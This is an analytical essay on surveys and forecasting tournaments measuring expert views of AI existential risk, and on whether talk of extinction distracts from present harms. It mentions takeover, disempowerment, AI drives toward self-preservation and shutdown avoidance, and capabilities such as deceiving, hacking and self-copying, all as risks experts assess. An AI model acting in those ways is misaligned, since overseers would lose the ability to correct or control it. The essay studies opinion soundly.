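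Malicious use was the most common concern, named by 10.6% of respondents, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use and counted deliberate harm as malicious use. The public's poor understanding of AI, general effects on society, hype, and bias came next, each named by about 5%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them.

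### What the 3% leaves out

Four other categories are close to existential risk, and the team counted each of them separately.

| Category | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Making high-stakes decisions with AI without knowing whether it is aligned |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
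| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | AGI is coming and "we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable |

The shares of the five categories in the table add up to 12%, but an answer in two categories is counted twice. The proportion of answers in at least one category could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if every such answer were in three categories, to 12%, if none were in more than one. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of another group of worries, malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, whose separate shares add up to 26.8%. With the same degree of overlap, the five categories in the table would cover about 11% of answers. They may well overlap more, since someone who writes about extinction can easily mention alignment in the same sentence.

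Not all of these answers express a fear of catastrophe. The one about AGI in the table hardly expresses a fear, and someone who worries about alignment may be thinking of a biased loan decision. But the disempowerment example describes an existential risk, although the team didn't count it as one. The answers on malicious use may also include some catastrophic fears, since a fear of an engineered virus would most likely be counted there. So 3% is too low an estimate of the share whose main worry was losing control of AI, 12% is probably too high, and neither figure covers fear of catastrophic misuse.

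A small share of answers in a survey like this doesn't mean that AI researchers dismiss a risk. People could name only one worry, and the team sorted their answers into 51 categories, so nearly every category was bound to be small. Even the most common worry appeared in just over one answer in ten. Privacy accounted for 4.0% of the answers, the environment for 1.3% and fraud for 0.9%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry about how people deploy it. The many answers about how AI is used support this. But 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so the 51% may have had very different machines in mind. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less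 likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Researchers' worries therefore depended partly on how powerful they expected AI to become.

The survey's other well-known result is that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who thought the risks and benefits were about equal, so not all of them were optimistic. The result is also consistent with the AI Impacts survey, where most respondents were optimists.

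### How both surveys can be right

Suppose AI Impacts asks an image recognition researcher in October 2023 how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or something comparable, and she writes 5%. The following July, UCL asks what worries her most. She hasn't changed her mind, but she writes "fake videos before elections", because she sees more of them every month and is almost certain they will get worse. If every researcher answered as she did, the first survey would accurately report a median of 5%, and the second would accurately report that nobody put existential risk first.

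A researcher may believe there is a 5% chance of human extinction and still worry more about fake videos. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos, so she would have to name extinction if she worried in proportion to the expected harm. But people rarely do that, and tend to worry about what they can see, what seems nearly certain, or what they might be able to do something about. A person can know that a house fire would be worse than a rent increase and still lie awake over the rent. Or the researcher may not hold the 5% very firmly, and may have typed it because a small round number seemed reasonable. The UCL result is a slight reason to suspect this of some AI Impacts respondents, but it can't show how many.

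For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts saw one another's answers and reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction. All the experts then chose the three risks that concerned them most.

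Among the five risks the panel rated most severe, dangerous capabilities (AI that can deceive, hack, help design weapons or copy itself) got the highest average probability of catastrophe, 21.5%. But only 21.6% of the panel put it among their three main concerns, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had picked three of the 24 risks at random. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the panel's concerns but only twentieth in severity. A high estimate of catastrophe often didn't make a risk one of the specialists' main concerns, even though they considered probability and priority in the same survey.

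The comparison isn't perfect, because the experts gave probabilities only for risks in their own fields but chose their concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried than other experts. That makes the percentages a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe, but it doesn't explain why the panel's probabilities and concerns didn't match.

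### Why some experts worry less

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, and 111 experts took part. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

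Of these experts, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. The gap between Field's 77% and UCL's 3% is mostly due to the different questions. Field's survey asked whether catastrophic risks deserved any concern, while UCL's asked respondents for their greatest concern without naming any risks.

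The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that could develop a drive to preserve itself.

Field also asked how well the experts knew terms from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the argument that a capable system will seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever its goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract misstates this result, saying that only 21% had heard of the term. Experts who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising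 systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew this term thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The safety researchers, about ten people at most, knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they alone could have produced much of this correlation.

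Even if the link is real, worry could be the cause, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means, though most of them couldn't have explained the term.

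Field tested whether a short reading would change experts' views. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and afterwards. One text was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, and another was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. The experts found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts clearly changed their views. This is weak evidence that scepticism doesn't come mainly from not having heard the arguments, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people reached that stage.

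### Three surveys that did not ask about extinction

Writers often cite three other surveys of experts alongside UCL's, but they say little about existential risk.

The smallest survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies. It was part of a study of 17 topics that a panel of 24 researchers, led by AAAI president Francesca Rossi, carried out from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). AAAI ran the survey to include its wider membership and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 53% were in North America (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

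O'Donovan and colleagues quote two of the survey's results. Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. The first result may help explain why few researchers name extinction as their main worry, since people who think dangerous systems require some unknown invention have less reason to fear them soon. But it is a forecast about one technical route, and AI has advanced so much since then that the same people might answer differently now. The second result is compatible with almost any view of extinction, because a researcher afraid of losing control would choose the safer option, and so would one who cares only about reliable medical software.

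The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024. It drew them from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including some on policy, business and ethics (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The sample therefore included the kind of researcher that Margaret Mitchell complained AI Impacts had left out. The responses are unweighted and represent only the people who gave them.

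Seventy percent of these experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. About two thirds said the same about impersonation, 60% about the misuse of personal data, 55% about bias and 25% about job losses. The general public was equally worried about bias but more than twice as likely to be worried about jobs (56%). Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. McClain and colleagues report only concerns about near-term harms, not extinction or loss of control, so the survey can't show whether experts feared near-term harms more than extinction.

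A 2025 article by Bao, Calice and Brossard reports on a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues consider more robust than most. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, while 21% were simply positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Bao's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, has the same number of respondents and the same 8% response rate, so the article almost certainly uses the same data. Bao collected the dissertation's data in March and April 2022, more than six months before the release of ChatGPT.

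The scientists, all authors based in the United States, rated four possible benefits and four possible risks. The risks were greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and job losses, but not extinction. Bao grouped the scientists somewhat differently in the dissertation than in the article. The share with mixed feelings was again 41%, but the share of sceptics was 21%, more than double the article's figure. If the answers are the same, only the method of grouping them can have changed, and a reader who mistook the two publications for separate surveys would wrongly conclude that scepticism had halved in three years.

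### Why a single survey cannot show a shift

UCL asked its question only once, in the summer of 2024, when 3.4% of respondents named existential risk. Nobody had put the question to a comparable sample a year earlier, at the height of the public warnings, so the survey can't show whether the share had fallen (from 10%, say), risen (from 1%, say) or stayed the same.

The date of publication adds to the confusion. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first results in March 2025 in *Visions, values, voices*, whose summary lists thirteen findings, none of them about existential risk. The 3% figure became prominent with the March 2026 paper. When Nature cited it the following month, the answers were 21 months old, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for researchers' views in 2026.

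Comparing different groups of people is no better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence. Undergraduates at one university aren't a sample of American voters, so the thirty-point difference doesn't show whether anyone's opinion had changed.

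The surveys allow a rough comparison over time. In October 2023, when warnings of extinction were still frequent, AI Impacts respondents rated the spread of false information as deserving serious concern more often than any other scenario. Misinformation was third in UCL's survey the following summer, and inaccurate information was at the top of Pew's list that autumn. The lists and wording differ too much to measure a change of a few points. But the results count against the idea that near-term harms overtook extinction among researchers' concerns during 2024, because near-term harms were already ahead in October 2023.

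The newest survey is too small to extend this comparison. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), published in November, compared the views of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with those of 212 members of the public on topics including risks and benefits, copyright, art and machine consciousness. Among the practitioners, 31% supported letting companies train models on copyrighted material without consent, compared with only 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents in 2025 through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, so the sample is not representative of any particular population.

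Repeating the UCL survey would be a proper test of whether researchers' concerns have shifted. The team has published its questions. With another 3,700 or so answers sorted into the same categories, a change of about one percentage point in the share naming existential risk could be distinguished from chance.

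## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Participants in forecasting tournaments and standing panels explain their estimates in writing, whereas respondents to the AI Impacts survey could give a probability without a reason. Tournament participants also read each other's arguments and can revise their answers. The organisers combine questions about 2100 with questions that will be resolved within a few years, so they can later check the accuracy of the short-term forecasts.

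### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other risks to humanity. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on subjects such as foreign elections and the price of gold.

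Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, before the organisers mixed the two groups. At the end, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash. Nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

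The definitions were strict. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) explains that a "catastrophe" had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. These were the final medians for 2100, with the AI and nuclear rows showing only the experts in that field:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
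| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes bring extinction | 0.004% | almost the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed about the risk from asteroids, where there is a long record to go by, so the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed far more about what would follow. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

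Many of the arguments for a low extinction estimate concerned the difficulty of reaching every survivor. One team noted that roughly ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, and others doubted that a machine would hunt down people who posed no threat to it. Neither of the tournament's two outcomes included permanent rule by machines over a surviving population.

### What months of argument changed

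At the start, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimates, but their median was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because the news about AI was also changing during those months.

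Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggested that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the result will embarrass them, and a forecast for 2100 carries almost no such risk. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI, gave more mundane explanations. He wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, and that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

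Who took part may also have affected the forecasts. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These differences probably raised the experts' figures. But three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

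The institute then studied a narrower subject with a smaller group, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. At the start, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Karger thought both sides understood each other's arguments by then, so ignorance of those arguments is an unlikely explanation for their remaining disagreement.

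Much of the disagreement was about timing. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and counted either extinction or the death of half of humanity with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics also thought AI could go badly wrong, but they expected that to take much longer.

### Which group forecast better

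By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Typical individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

AI was different because both groups underestimated its progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

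The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk, so the results don't justify trusting the experts' 3% more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The results support the premise that AI will advance quickly, but they can't settle whether people will be able to control it, which is where the two groups disagreed.

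In the lightning experiment, examples of rare events lowered the public's estimates by a factor of almost a million, which casts doubt on the tournament's small numbers too. Without those examples, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 2%, between the experts' and the superforecasters' medians. When the researchers later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left, so they may have meant only "very unlikely".

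### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament was a single, long study of opinion. In June 2025 the institute started a panel that answers new questions every month and can return to old ones. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at frontier AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer too. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Narayanan, who argued that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper, so the project isn't run only by people who expect disaster.

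The ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, defined as in the tournament by the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
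| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid AI progress matters because it gives governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe this century to AI.

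The 2% and 10% estimates each assume a particular pace of progress, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. Weighting them would require the probability of each pace. The panel's first report gave figures of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* showed that these were predictions of what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, not probabilities of each pace. The organisers have since corrected the question's wording.

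Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fifty deaths is the scale of a bad train crash, so someone could be nearly certain of such an event without fearing extinction. Strikingly, though, superforecasters gave the highest estimate of the three groups, after giving such low figures for extinction in 2022.

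So far the panel has published one repeated question, on AI's impact. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is decent evidence that the same people came to expect a larger impact from AI, but the change was modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their first answer. It doesn't show that they became more afraid, and in the later survey 57.5% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the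 next twenty years.

### Fifty-nine people at a summit

A far higher figure comes from February 2026, when the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, surveyed people who were about to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

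The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have mostly decided already that it is serious. The effect is large, since the lowest answer anyone gave at the summit was 5%, which was the median among AI Impacts respondents for a similar outcome within a hundred years. The summit's question covered every cause, which would raise the answers somewhat, but surely not by enough to explain the difference.

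Even in this group, people interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on events.

### Why these figures do not form a trend

These forecasts are all real, but comparing them doesn't show whether alarm has risen or fallen. Comparing the tournament experts' 12% from 2022 with the panel's 2% from 2026 would suggest that alarm had collapsed, while going from 3% in 2022 to 10%, or to the summit's 25%, would suggest that it had grown.

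The tournament's 12% and the panel's 2% both concern a disaster of the same size by the same year, but only the 2% is conditional on slow progress. An overall estimate from the panel would probably lie between its 2% and its 10%, which still looks like a fall. But the difference could be due entirely to who was asked, because the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI scientists, while the tournament's experts came heavily from effective altruism. Comparing the 3% with the 10% would mean comparing extinction with a disaster that most people survive. Other panels define disaster differently again. Saeri and colleagues used the same $100 billion in losses as the 2026 panel's smaller disaster, but their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high, and they asked about five years instead of twenty-four.

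Small details of a definition can also determine whether a forecast comes true. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after that survey closed, the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. This restriction didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

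A valid comparison would need the same answer format and the same assumptions about progress, as well as the same question and comparable people at two dates. If it surveyed the same people again, it would also need to report how individual answers changed, since a median can move just because some people drop out. It would also need to account for there being less time left before a fixed deadline. Someone who in 2022 put the risk at 3% by 2100, and thought the danger was equal every year, should say about 2.8% in 2026 without having changed their mind, because four of the years have passed. With a 2030 deadline, their estimate would fall by about half.

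The closest thing to such a test from the months when the public warnings began is a very small follow-up in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4. The institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their estimates. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe had meanwhile risen from 6% to 15% in about a year, but anyone can join the site, so new members with higher estimates may have caused the rise. The 2026 panel started too late to show what happened in 2023 and 2024, though it could track fear of catastrophe from now on by repeating the questions of its ninth survey. For the earlier period, the best remaining option is to ask the tournament's 169 participants again, because they first answered before both ChatGPT and the warnings.

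## Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Even if experts are right about the risk of extinction, their warnings could do damage by drawing attention or money away from near-term harms. Critics made this charge, the distraction hypothesis, within days of the pause letter, and some still make it in late 2026. Experiments and counts can at least partly test it because it is a claim about cause and effect, but most people who asserted or denied it in 2023 cited neither.

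### What the critics said

Four researchers who had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made an early version of this argument. One of them, Timnit Gebru, had lost her job at Google over the paper. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied to the pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds. Meanwhile, they wrote, companies were exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions.

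Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell went too far in saying that the March 2023 AI pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since its signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs. Their other complaint, which doesn't depend on anyone being distracted, was that talk of digital minds moves responsibility from the companies that build a system to the system itself.

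That June, Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly, its director at the time, objected the following month in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They found it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They added that the two kinds of risk are connected because, for example, societies will cope worse with every other threat if addictive algorithms damage people's mental health.

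Jecker, Atuire and three other ethicists argued in *AI and the falling sky* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2024) that existential risk makes headlines so easily that people give it too much weight. They said this diverts attention from AI's present harms, such as biased medical advice and invented legal precedents, from its benefits, such as the discovery of new antibiotics, and from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons. They still concluded that people should take existential risk from AI seriously alongside these other concerns.

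### Public attention, money and legislative time

The critics describe two mechanisms that could work separately. The first concerns public attention. Noema argued that people have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a frightening subject can draw a whole society's attention. The second concerns money and legislative time. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (Jecker and colleagues, 2024) added that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers who study future threats. Evidence about one mechanism is weak evidence about the other, because a legislature could spend its only hearing of the year on rogue AI while the public remained as worried about deepfakes as ever.

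Attention is limited, but existential risk could draw it from tax policy or football rather than from near-term harms. Fear of extinction might even lead a senator to hold a first hearing on AI and then ask about privacy and jobs, as senators did in July 2023. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view would direct resources away from the global poor. That supports the idea that money shifts between causes, but a donor who funds AI safety instead of malaria nets doesn't reduce funding for research on biased algorithms.

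In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda and colleagues examined the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its defenders say, for instance, that such talk causes the distraction by increasing hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting speed of development made more people worry about extinction. They also doubted that OpenAI used talk of extinction as a distraction, because its non-disparagement agreements limited what staff could say about harms of every kind.

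They conceded that a warning could distract people if it was very abstract, concerned only future systems and openly played down present harms. Some warnings come close to this. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Tegmark's answer to a 2023 question about dangers such as biometric surveillance: once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton, asked that year about the risks Gebru had described, said that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. A person can agree with both remarks about which danger is worse and still want action on bias, but a listener could easily take them as a reason to stop caring about it.

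### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested the effect of extinction talk on public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

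One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. These were the estimated effects of reading about existential risk:

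| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
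| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, and a few would look true by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

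Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If it had also distracted them from immediate risks, the effects on their views of those risks would be negative, but only one of the seven is. In May, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, with more participants, the effect was slightly positive, so the drop in May was probably due to chance. Still, the article's title is stronger than its results support, because they show no consistent distraction but don't rule it out.

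In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd, since extinction would surely be worse than biased hiring. Many may have rated every harm near the top of the scale. If so, the impact ratings are a poor way to detect whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

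Participants also didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. They could give extinction and deepfakes eight out of ten each, but the distraction hypothesis is about what people neglect when they can't attend to everything. Asking participants which risks to prioritize would test that better. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in their earlier experiments, but they based their conclusion on the three kinds of rating.

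Five headlines are also very little compared with months of news. By February 2024 the control group had lived through almost a year of public warnings, so if those warnings had already dulled everyone's concern about present harms, the experiments couldn't have detected it. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't study legislators or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that their result weighs against a simple version of the crowding-out hypothesis for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

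### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023 a writer from the effective altruism community who worked in AI governance looked for evidence of distraction outside the laboratory. The writer admitted being closer to people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. The analysis covered policies, Google searches, Twitter (now X) followers and grants, and made a comparison with environmentalism.

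President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as the dangers of advanced systems. But the Bletchley summit offered some evidence that talk of extinction does crowd out present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings of spring 2023. Interest in AI generally was also rising, so the writer used a statistical model to try to isolate the effect of interest in existential risk. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. The writer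 named copyright as the only possible case of distraction, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative, at −0.1, with a margin of error that excluded zero. The model assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, and the writer accepted that this was untrue.

Critics of existential-risk talk gained followers faster during the warnings than before them. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, all had sudden jumps in followers. This may be because journalists wanted someone to argue the other side. If so, the debate about extinction gave these critics a larger audience, though perhaps mostly for their views on extinction.

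Grants to organisations that work on present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying how soon they would spend it. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the warnings.

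The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and one could argue that climate change has drawn attention away from it. But rich countries brought their air pollution under control before they began to worry about the climate. The writer came to think that the argument about distraction mattered less than the one about the size of the risks, because people who agreed on the risks would have little left to dispute.

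Those figures stop in 2023, and later ones don't allow a proper comparison. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) cites a 2023 overview for the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. The foundation also helped to fund the AI Impacts survey. The paper gives neither a yearly breakdown nor a matching total for work on present harms. There seems to be no good data series that tracks funding or searches for both subjects up to 2026.

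### What journalists covered

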